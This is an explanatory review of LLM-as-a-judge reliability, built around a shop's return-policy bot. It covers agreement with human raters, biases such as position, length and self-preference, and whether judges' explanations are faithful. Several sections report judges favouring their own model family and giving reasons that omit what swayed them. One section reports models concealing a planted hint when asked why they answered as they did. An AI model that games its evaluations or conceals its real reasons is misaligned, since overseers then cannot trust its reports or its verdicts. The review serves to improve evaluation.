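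This evidence is indirect because Norman and colleagues didn't test whether each judge could solve the problems it graded. They also turned off or restricted several models' built-in reasoning to keep conditions comparable. This probably lowered those judges' scores on problems that need several steps, so a team that leaves reasoning on may get better verdicts.

A judge that is given the correct refund only has to compare amounts, and one that is given the policy can check the return period the same way. A reference helps less when the judge must also decide whether an argument is sound. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o was given the correct legal analysis but still awarded 28 of 30 points for legal provisions to rulings that deserved none.

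A more capable model isn't always a better judge. *MeditronFO* also compared judges on 576 pairs of medical answers on which all the reviewing clinicians agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced model tested, matched the clinicians on 65.5% of pairs, while the much smaller Gemma-4-31B matched them on 76.6%. All the judges ran with reasoning turned off. These scores measure agreement with clinicians' preferences, so a model can know more medicine than the others and still score lower because it weighs the merits of an answer differently.

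### When experts disagree

Those 576 pairs were the easy ones. Clinicians disagreed on more than half of the 1,325 pairs that at least two of them had reviewed. Across all 1,325, agreement between two clinicians who reviewed the same pair had a kappa of only 0.223.

The choice of pairs greatly affects how good the judge looks. The table shows Gemma-4-31B's agreement with the clinicians' most common verdict on three selections of pairs, as reported in *MeditronFO*.

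| Pairs included | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,325 | 61.6% | 0.361 |
| The 576 unanimous pairs | 76.4% | 0.583 |
| Unanimous pairs, leaving out ties | 86.1% | 0.715 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 86% agreement for a judge that matches clinicians 62% of the time. Even the lower figure is slightly better than that of a typical clinician, who matched the most common verdict of the others in only 58.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.309. Safety was the hardest criterion. On the unanimous pairs, the kappa for which answer was safer was only 0.306 among clinicians and 0.311 between the judge and clinicians.

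Human graders also disagree with each other. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can replicate social-science studies, three people with research experience graded each checkpoint, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.591. If people disagree as much about machine-learning code, some of the judge errors reported in *PaperBench* may be errors in the human labels.

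Disagreement doesn't always mean someone made a mistake. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study rating tasks with more than one reasonable answer, which they call indeterminate. Rating the answer "You have about a month" is indeterminate if the rubric doesn't specify whether an approximate period counts. A rater who considers both verdicts defensible still has to choose one, and her choice may reflect only a habit of giving the benefit of the doubt.

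Validating judges by how often they agree with human raters on forced pass/fail verdicts can lead a team to pick the wrong judge. Suppose the raters and one judge all consider the same 100 replies borderline. When forced to choose, the raters pass 80% and the judge passes 20%. If their choices are otherwise random, they agree on only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the replies. A second judge that misses the ambiguity and passes every reply agrees with the raters on 80%, so it would score higher in validation.

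Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in a large set of online comments rated for toxicity by people. They compared how often five judges would agree with the raters on whether to allow or remove a comment. In one scenario, 30% of the raters who had chosen "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The usual method, choosing the judge that best matches the majority label, then selected one that made the correct decision 55% of the time, while the best judge did so 84% of the time.

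That result depends on the 30% figure, which the researchers assumed because the original raters could give only one answer. When they assumed 20% or less, choosing a judge by its agreement with the majority label identified the best one, while one of the alternative measures led to a much worse choice. The experiment shows that forcing raters to give a single answer can hide information that matters, but it doesn't show how often this leads teams to choose the wrong judge in practice.

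The paper recommends letting raters record their uncertainty, for example with a "maybe" option. In its simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. A single forced rating differed from the decision of the full population of raters on 30% of items. The shop can settle such questions in its rubric, but clinicians can't remove real medical uncertainty that way.

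### Is agreement with people enough?

These comparisons, except those with checkable answers, assume that human labels measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues note that audits of judge reliability test judges against fixed labels without auditing the labels. Chehbouni and colleagues make a broader version of this critique using measurement theory, the social-science study of how to measure abstract qualities.

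Some researchers argue that LLM judges are accepted mostly on the basis of convergent validity, which means that a new measure (the judge's scores) correlates with an established one (human scores). This works only if the human scores are valid, and the evidence for that is often weak. Reviews of human evaluation have found vague instructions, missing definitions and little agreement about what terms such as "fluency" mean.

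In SummEval, a popular set of human ratings for news summaries, annotators rated five summaries together on a scale of 1 to 5, with fluency defined as the quality of individual sentences. Later studies compared judges with those ratings but gave the judges a different task. One used a scale of 1 to 3, another added a scale of 1 to 100, and a third asked for the more fluent of two summaries without defining fluency. A high correlation would then show that the judge's scores resemble the human ones, but not that both measure fluency.

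The critique lists other forms of validity that a correlation doesn't establish. In the shop's case, they lead to questions such as these:

- Does the rubric cover everything that makes a reply correct, including the condition that goods be unused? This is content validity.
- Does the clarity score stay the same when only the return period changes? If not, the judge is mixing up two qualities, a failure of discriminant validity.
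- Do customers who receive passing replies make fewer mistaken returns? This is predictive validity.

A judge's fluent, plausible output gives it high face validity, meaning it looks right, which can discourage people from asking the other questions. GPT-4o's marks in the Polish exam also came with written feedback.

Human grading is flawed too. The physicians in HealthBench agreed with each other less than Gemma agreed with them, and the alternative to a judge is often one hurried person or no check at all. Chehbouni and colleagues' own argument depends on the fact that people err. Their position paper draws on earlier studies, many of them of models that are now outdated, so it gives no error rate for a current judge.

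The reply justifies comparing a judge with a typical human grader instead of a perfect one. It doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are correct, because a judge can agree with experts who all make the same mistake. The same error rate can also do more harm when one judge grades every response, because it may repeat one mistake thousands of times, while several reviewers are more likely to make different ones.

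The shop can avoid part of this problem because its most important requirement, a correct return period, is a matter of fact. It can write test replies with return periods it knows to be right or wrong, then measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity without relying on anyone's opinion. For tone and clarity, the best available standard is labels from several people, and the shop should measure how often those people agree with each other before it treats the judge's disagreement with them as error.

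## What changes a verdict without changing the quality of the output?

The shop can also use replies it knows are right or wrong to find out what else affects the judge. Suppose a correct reply passes, but fails when someone puts the same words in a bulleted list. One such failure may be random variation. If bulleted replies fail more often than plain ones over many runs, the judge has a bias, meaning its verdict changes systematically because of something the rubric does not ask about. It would not be bias if the rubric required plain paragraphs, because the judge would then be right to fail the list.

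A pass/fail verdict may depend on the reply's length, layout or confident tone, how the tester words the rubric, which model family wrote the reply, or how lenient the judge is in general. Position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, mainly matters when a judge compares two outputs.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

To detect a bias, a tester changes one feature of an output, keeps everything else the same and compares the verdicts. Dev and colleagues, at the research organization RAND, automated this in an open-source library called the Judge Reliability Harness. One language model edits the outputs, another checks the edits, and a person can accept, correct or reject each one. The library makes these kinds of test items:

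- **Label flips** rewrite an output so that it clearly breaks the rubric but keeps its topic and structure. The verdict should change.
- **Layout changes** add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces or indent lines, without touching the words.
- **Paraphrases** change the wording but keep the meaning.
- **Longer and shorter versions** keep the same facts.
- **Identical copies** show how much verdicts vary when nothing changes.
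- **Graded samples** are new outputs written to deserve each score on a scale.

For AI agents, the library edits the transcript of a multi-step run. One model plans the edits, and another makes them one at a time, taking earlier edits into account. The edits either add a violation to a good transcript or correct the faults in a bad one.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on four benchmarks. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges mostly give yes-or-no verdicts about dangerous or harmful content. On PERSUADE, they score school essays from 1 to 6. AgentHarm covers agents that receive harmful requests. The table shows how often verdicts matched the expected ones on the first three benchmarks, averaged over the four judges.

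| Change to the output | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copy) | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout (average of three tests) | 78.3% | 55.6% | 42.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 72.5% | not reported | 47.5% |
| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% | not run |

No judge was reliable throughout. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on both FORTRESS and HarmBench, but it matched the expected verdict on only 38% of the identical copies in HarmBench.

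Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes hurt judges' performance more than paraphrases do. That holds on HarmBench and PERSUADE, but on FORTRESS paraphrases hurt it far more. The judges' scores also reflect mistakes they would have made on the original output, so identical copies are a better point of comparison. On PERSUADE, judges did worse on identical copies than on outputs with a new layout, so layout doesn't explain the low scores there. The best evidence of a layout effect comes from HarmBench, where judges scored about 13 points lower on outputs with a new layout than on identical copies.

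The judges also looked more fragile on the six-level scale than on yes/no questions. Part of that gap comes from the number of labels, because a random guess matches half the time with two labels but only 17% of the time with six. PERSUADE also counts a one-point change as a miss, even if it wouldn't cross a pass mark.

A more worrying weakness appeared on the agent transcripts, where Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 on this benchmark, gave the right verdict on 93.75% of the corrected transcripts but only 68.75% of the subtly broken ones. As a release gate, it would rarely block good work but would let through nearly a third of such violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the corrected transcripts (75%) than on the broken ones (87.5%).

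These samples are too small to rank the four judges, but the results are enough to show that a team should run such tests on its own judge. Most tests had ten items per judge, so one verdict moved a judge's score by ten points. The agent tests had 16, so Opus 4.5's 68.75% is 11 transcripts out of 16, which is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 86%.

Automatic edits also need checking. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to contain a violation, partly because the editing model's safety training interfered.

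### Do longer replies score higher?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that LLM judges favored longer answers. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's choice for 21 judges on MT-Bench. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103, where 0 means no linear relationship and 0.01 corresponds to 0.01% of the variance. They contrast this with 2023 research in which, by their account, style and length explained 20–40% of the variance.

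This is good news for model rankings, but it doesn't rule out bias in pass/fail tests. A judge that gives every long reply extra credit may show little bias when it compares two long replies, because both benefit. In a pass/fail test, the same credit could lift both over the threshold. Norman and colleagues used only one benchmark and one prompt, and they warn against applying their measurement to other rubrics.

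A correlation between length and verdicts also doesn't hold quality fixed, so it can misleadingly suggest a strong length bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides an example. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge.

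But Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored almost the same on average (0.875 and 0.868 of full marks, respectively). One of the sets of short answers scored highest. Lin's explanation is that, within a question, an answer that covers more of the required points is both longer and better, so the judges were rewarding the points. This is probably right, but no person graded the answers, so if Sonnet's were weaker, a bonus for length could have raised them to the same score.

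The Judge Reliability Harness avoids this problem by lengthening the same answer. Judges matched the expected verdict less often on the longer versions than on identical copies in FORTRESS, and more often in HarmBench. Those match rates don't show whether the judges became more generous or more severe, which a tester needs to know. To find out, the shop could take 50 wrong replies, add two paragraphs of accurate but irrelevant information to each, and count how many more pass.

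### Tone, wording and leniency

Tone is harder to isolate than length. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes judges that may mistake polite or emotional wording for quality, or score an answer higher for citing an expert or a standard, even an invented one. The shop could test for this by comparing the verdicts on "You have 14 days" and "Our returns specialists confirm that you have 14 days." Both replies are wrong, so both should fail. The added words must not change what the reply promises, the way replacing "will" with "should" does.

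The best evidence that judges usually ignore style is Chen and colleagues' study of overstated scientific claims, where 94.5% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. At a similar rate, a suite of 200 tests would still have about 11 changed verdicts. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that outputs can also contain deliberate or accidental text that sways a judge.

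Small changes to a judge's prompt can substantially alter its judgments even when the meaning stays the same, according to research cited in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025). A developer who tidies up a rubric may therefore change the pass rate without meaning to. The developer can check for this by grading the same saved replies once with the new rubric and twice with the old one. The second run with the old rubric shows how much the verdicts vary when the wording stays the same.

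Lin's experiment suggests that wording matters less when the judge has the official answer. On 12 of the questions, deleting the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer raised scores by only 0.016 of full marks. Deleting both raised scores by 0.074, and the judges agreed with each other much less.

Leniency is a tendency to pass outputs that the rubric should fail, whoever wrote them. It varies widely between models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. For sets chosen by other models, Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 6.02 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave 3.50. Leniency causes false passes in a pass/fail test, but largely cancels out in a pairwise comparison because both answers benefit.

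### The order of answers and options

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge should choose the first answer in half of these comparisons, and the bias is the distance from one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose the answer in its favored position about 69% of the time. Newer models were not always less biased, as GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.045.

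Zheng and colleagues reported position bias in 2023. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which swapping the order of the answers changed 25–50% of verdicts. Among the judges they tested for this, the average was about 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. A small overall bias can hide many such changes, because a judge may favor the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. Minimax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, but swapping the answers changed 18% of its MT-Bench verdicts, though some of those changes were random.

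Older open-weight models can be much worse. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of their verdicts, and 78.8% of Gemma's. A reversal rate above 50% means that the order is affecting the verdicts. Indecision alone can't produce such a rate, because if a judge chooses one answer with probability p whatever the order, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

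Even in a pass/fail test, where the judge sees only one reply, the order of the scores in the rubric can affect the verdict. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) compare choosing a score from a list of descriptions to answering a multiple-choice question. They tested six open-weight judges, rotating the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would choose each position on a five-point list 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B was biased toward the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias.

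The bias remained with only two options. Gemma-3-27B's average bias was then equivalent to choosing the favored position about 59% of the time. In a test like the shop's, listing "fail" before "pass" could therefore change some verdicts. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

The order of criteria also affects scores. When Xu and colleagues asked for several scores in one call, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. This is another reason for the shop to grade the return period in a separate call.

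### Does a judge favor its own model family?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better.

One way to measure a judge's bias toward its own answers is to compare its scores with an independent standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the scores a judge gives its own answers and subtracts separate "gold" judgments of the same answers, so only the excess counts as bias.

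Awuni and colleagues measure family bias by comparing how much support different judges give to the same model family's answers. Yi judges gave Yi's answers 49.7% support and other judges gave them 42.1%, a family bonus of 7.6 percentage points. Comparing Yi judges' support for Yi's answers with their support for other families' answers shows no bias, because Yi's answers were the weakest. By that method Qwen, which wrote the strongest answers, appears to have a bias of 16 points, but its bonus is also 7.6 points when its judges are compared with other judges. All four families had a positive bonus, from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

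Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. The judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of text from their own family as to text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured family effect by 61%. The researchers call this a statistical association because it doesn't prove that familiar text causes higher scores.

Even when the right answers are known, researchers can mistake a judge's confusion for favoritism. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measuring how often the judge voted for it. Only the difference between this rate and the rate at which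 the judge voted for its own wrong answer counts as self-preference.

This control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments. On multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave 35.5% of its vote to its own wrong answers, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave to another model's wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, however, 19.3 of the original 62.0 percentage points of self-preference remained. Most of the judges were older models, and all the comparisons were pairwise.

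*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the most relevant study for pass/fail grading. Pombal, Rei and Martins used requirements that code can check, such as "no commas" or passing a unit test, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. For each of 12 judges, they divided its false-pass rate on its own outputs by its rate on outputs from unrelated models. A judge that is equally lenient toward both gets a ratio of 1.

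On simple instructions, most judges' ratios were close to 1, and only two were clearly higher. On programming problems, where the judge had to predict whether code would pass a test, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio reflects a small number of errors, concentrated in its own code. The ratio stayed well above 1 on all but the easiest problems to judge, which counts against the explanation that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. GPT-5 may also have made the same mistake when writing the code and when judging it, which would produce a false pass even without favoritism.

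Pombal and colleagues also tested the judges on HealthBench's medical conversations, where a majority vote of five judges had to serve as the standard. GPT-5 scored its own outputs about 4 points out of 100 higher than its usual severity would predict. Both Llama judges were harsher on their own outputs than on those of unrelated models. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. It was also stronger for negatively worded criteria, which describe a fault the output should not have, such as "The reply invents a condition."

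Two other studies found no general self-preference when judges graded one item at a time. In Lin's exams, where most questions had an official answer, the Luna judges gave Luna's answers 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, while the Sonnet judges gave Luna's 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. The exams covered only one model per family and 24 questions, so they could have missed a small bias.

Chae and colleagues removed the effect of writing style by having each model choose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200. Some judges scored their own choices higher than other models' choices, and some scored them lower. The average difference was almost exactly zero after the researchers excluded two judges that barely distinguished between the sets and accounted for the quality of the choices and each judge's severity.

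Ten LLM judges were told, sometimes falsely, who had selected each set they scored. They scored a set about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label read "your own selection" than when it read "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this effect. Testers can prevent it by not mentioning the author in the judge's prompt.

These results suggest that self-preference is weakest when the judge can compare an output with a known answer and strongest when it must work out the answer or rely on taste. No study has tested this directly with the same judges and outputs.

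### When the judge and the bot are related

The shop's bot and its judge may well come from the same company, even if the team has avoided accidentally setting a model to grade itself. The risk of bias is probably small when the judge checks the return period, because the policy is in its prompt. Bias is more likely when it grades tone and clarity, because it has no stored answer to check against.

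Suppose the bot writes 200 replies, 40 of them bad, and the judge normally passes 10 of the bad replies and 152 of the good ones. If the judge is 50% more likely to pass a bad reply when the bot is from the judge's own model family, it will pass 15 bad replies instead of 10. The number of good replies it passes stays the same, so the pass rate rises from 81% to 83.5%.

This does the most harm when the team chooses between two models for the bot. If the team switches from an unrelated model to one from the judge's family, the pass rate may rise by those 2.5 points even though the replies are no better. Comparing two versions of a prompt for the same bot is safer because the family bonus applies to both, though it may differ slightly between them.

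To check, the team can save the replies from both candidate bots and have a judge from a third model family grade them too. Suppose the usual judge passes 84% of the replies from its relative and 80% from the unrelated bot, while the outside judge passes 76% of each. The outside judge is stricter, but strictness alone would lower both pass rates about equally, so it wouldn't explain why the relative's 4-point advantage disappears. People should then read the replies on which the judges disagree, because the outside judge could be wrong.

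## Does the explanation show why an output passed or failed?

People reviewing replies that two judges disagree on usually read the judges' reasons too. Zheng and colleagues named scalability and these explanations as the two main benefits of LLM judges. But a judge generates its reason the same way it generates any other text, so the reason can be wrong even when the verdict is right.

### Agreement, truth and faithfulness

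A good reason agrees with the verdict and is true of the output. It is also faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the verdict. Suppose the shop's bot replies, "You have 14 days to send the jacket back," although the policy gives 30. A judge might return any of these:

| Verdict | Reason | Agrees with the verdict? | True of the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fail | The reply gives 14 days, but the policy gives 30. | yes | yes |
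| fail | The reply adds a restocking fee. | yes | no |
| pass | The reply gives 14 days, but the policy gives 30. | no | yes |

In the second row, a developer who finds no fee in the reply may dismiss a real failure. The third row is worse because the dashboard shows a pass, and people rarely read the reasons for passes.

A tester can't tell from the text of an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it gives the judge's actual reasons for the verdict. Suppose a bot says the return period is 14 days when it is 30, and puts this in a bulleted list. A judge biased against bulleted lists fails the reply and cites the wrong return period. The error is real, but the judge might have failed the reply without it. To find out, the tester can change 14 to 30, keep the list, and run the judge several times. If the judge still usually fails the reply, the wrong return period can't be the only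 reason it failed.

### Reason first or verdict first

A language model writes each token based on the tokens before it. If the judge writes its `pass` field before its `reason` field, the reason can only justify a verdict already given. Writing the reason first allows it to influence the verdict, but it may not, because a judge already likely to output "fail" can write a reason to match.

Many current models reason before they write their visible answer. A judge that does this may reach a verdict before it writes any visible field, so putting `reason` first no longer ensures that the reason came before the decision. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of this earlier reasoning instead of the original.

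Asking the model afterwards to explain its verdict may not reveal the real reason. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted a hint in a model's hidden reasoning and then asked why its answer had left out an item it normally included. They sorted the replies by whether the model disclosed the hint, made up another reason or evaded the question. As the title indicates, the models tended not to disclose the hint.

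### Does asking for a reason improve the verdict?

It would be natural to expect that a judge that has to explain itself judges more carefully. The experiments don't consistently support this.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four models on pairs of answers where the better one was known, both with and without writing a brief explanation before scoring. With probability-weighted scores, like G-Eval's, the prompts without an explanation did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one answer at a time, explaining first lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 79.3% to 72.7%. This is probably because a judge that has written out one line of reasoning puts nearly all its probability on one score, which removes the information that weighting uses.

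With plain scores the effect was smaller, and GPT-4o did slightly better with an explanation (85.1%) than without one (84.0%). Explanations also usually helped when the judge had to name the better of two answers. Asking for a reason first is therefore less of a risk for a team whose judge doesn't expose token probabilities.

Other results are mixed. Feng and colleagues found that removing the explanation usually made judges less consistent on easier pairs. On harder pairs, weaker models often did worse, but a few of the strongest did about as well or slightly better. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed better with human labels when it gave the score before the explanation. The researchers needed only the scores, so they could also stop the judge after about 10 tokens instead of 150.

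*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) comes closest to a pass/fail test. Five LLM judges read a programming task and a program, then decided whether the program met the requirements. The table gives their error rates on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, for a verdict alone and for a verdict followed by an explanation.

| Judge | False fails, verdict only | False fails, with reason | False passes, verdict only | False passes, with reason |
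|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 5.3% | 7.1% |

When asked for an explanation, GPT-4o and Llama became much stricter, Mistral became more lenient, and the other two judges barely changed. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so the text of the explanation can't have caused these shifts, but the request for one apparently did. In effect, the request changed the judge's threshold for passing an output, so a team that adds a reason field to a working judge should measure its sensitivity and specificity again.

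### How good are the reasons?

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, inspected explanations only after filtering out judges that failed more basic tests. They started with 37 general-purpose models and five prompts. Their eight datasets contained 534 items, all labeled by one person. Most items were chatbot answers that might be harmful, illegal or damaging to a brand.

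The first filter required models to return valid JSON in at least 90% of their responses to 15 harmless items, which left 30 models. The researchers made an exception for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which often left out closing brackets, and adjusted their code to read its output.

The second filter was correctness, measured by F1 score on about 30 items per dataset. Models of up to 9 billion parameters needed at least 0.85, and larger ones needed more than 0.9. The researchers also dropped some models because they were slow, and three OpenAI reasoning models because content filters blocked the test items. Twelve models and three prompts remained. One rejected prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, and it gave slightly worse results on average, especially with small models. GPT-4o did best on the full datasets, with an F1 score of 0.96.

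To check stability, Biskupski and Kleber ran every remaining combination five times at temperature zero. The lowest agreement between runs was 95.5%, and they dropped no judges at this stage. They then read a sample of explanations from three models. Up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ 32B were high quality, compared with 80–86% for Qwen2.5 7B.

One of Qwen's poor explanations was both false and inconsistent with its verdict. A user had asked how to steal valuable art, and the chatbot had refused. Qwen correctly labeled the refusal "not_illegal", but its explanation criticized the refusal for still giving some information on how to identify such items, when it gave none.

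These results are encouraging for simple tasks, but "high quality" was the researchers' own assessment, and the researchers themselves call for more objective measures. They also didn't test faithfulness. An explanation can point to the right passage and match the verdict without reflecting how the judge reached it.

Jin and Chen separately assessed the explanations that accompanied correct verdicts on faulty programs. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, 98.2% of GPT-4o's explanations described the symptom correctly, but only 59.1% identified the right type of bug. The symptom was often easy to describe because it was just that the program gave wrong output. A developer who trusted the diagnosis would often look for the wrong kind of mistake.

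Some explanations contradicted their verdicts. In these cases, GPT-4o mostly rejected outputs despite a favorable explanation (93% of 61 contradictions), while Gemini mostly accepted outputs despite describing faults in them (88% of 147). GPT-4o sorted the explanations, so these counts may contain errors. Dev and colleagues also saw frequent conflicts between Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning and its scores in early agent tests, but not in the other models they tried.

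### Do judges mention what influenced them?

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by adding an irrelevant detail that changes the verdict and checking whether the judge mentions it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached invented dates to pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, but in only 42% when they swapped the dates. It never mentioned the dates in its explanations, and instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

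A larger follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges. On factual questions, the dates appeared in 46% of Gemma 3 27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen3 235B's, but in none of the other four judges' reasons. When the judges compared stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 percentage points, though the dates never appeared in its reasons.

Counting how often explanations mention a hint is an imperfect test of their faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Still, if swapping the dates reverses a judge's choice, an explanation that mentions only clarity omits a factor that affected the choice. These judges gave their verdicts before their reasons, so judges that explain first might do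 better.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make a judge's reasons more faithful by locking in the evidence before scoring. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and can't edit them later. It then scores the texts using only those notes, and the scores determine the verdict.

The study tested this on five small open-weight models, which compared summaries that had false labels about who wrote them. When the researchers then revealed the true labels, judges with an ordinary prompt changed 76–85% of their verdicts, while judges with locked notes changed 5–22%. The study reports no confidence intervals and covers only pairwise comparison, so it doesn't show how much locked notes would help the shop's tests.

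### Can a convincing reason mislead a reviewer?

Palod and colleagues asked people to decide whether an AI's answers to hard science and math problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
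| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

One-sided explanations made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. But each group had only 25 people, and each person saw only four wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

Experience with AI may make people less likely to be misled by explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations misled people without AI experience into trusting a wrong suggestion in 73.3% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those with experience.

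Results are better when reviewers can easily check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents one click away. Explanations made no significant difference to how often people relied on the AI, even when it was wrong. But they did make people check less. Participants opened all the evidence 55–57% of the time when they had an explanation, compared with 83% when they didn't.

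The shop's review screen should therefore show the bot's reply and the policy next to the judge's reason. Better still, it could hide the judge's verdict and reason until the reviewer has recorded her own verdict.

Replacing the reviewer with a second model doesn't remove the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on questions about images. When the researchers added plausible explanations to wrong answers that the judges had called "definitely incorrect", the judges accepted 36–39% of those answers. Biskupski and Kleber had models review their own first verdicts and explanations. Nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse, though the stronger models lost only about 0.01 in F1 score.

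### What reasons are useful for

A judge's reason is most useful for finding the part of the output to check. If the judge quotes "14 days", the developer can find that passage and compare it with the policy. The reason alone doesn't show whether the verdict is right, so the developer still needs to make that comparison.

Reasons can also help sort failures. If the judge cites the return period for 18 of 30 failures and an invented fee for the other 12, the developer can read a few from each group before deciding what to fix.

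Explanations can also expose an ambiguous rubric, for example if the judge passes "about a month" as close enough in one test and fails it as inexact in another. Jin and Chen found that 14% of 4,190 explanations for false fails relied on a requirement that the task had never stated. If the judge keeps failing replies for not mentioning the receipt, the tester can add a line saying that replies don't have to mention it.

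### Checks that code can run

Code can reject some bad reasons automatically if the judge returns them in separate fields:

```json
{
  "quote": "You have 14 days",
  "broken_rule": "return_period",
  "pass": false
}
```

The check below confirms that the quotation appears in the bot's reply, that the rule exists, and that the verdict matches the rule field.

```python
RULES = {"return_period", "invented_condition"}

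def usable(judgment, reply):
    quote = judgment["quote"].strip()
    if not quote or quote not in reply:
        return False
    if judgment["pass"]:
        return judgment["broken_rule"] == "none"
    return judgment["broken_rule"] in RULES
```

The test for an empty quotation is needed because Python treats an empty string as part of every text. A real version should also ignore differences in spacing and quotation marks, and it needs a special value for omissions, since a reply that never mentions the return period has no faulty passage to quote.

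These checks catch invented quotations and contradictory fields, but they don't test whether the verdict is correct. If the judge quotes "thirty days" from a correct reply, names `return_period` and fails the reply, the code accepts the result.

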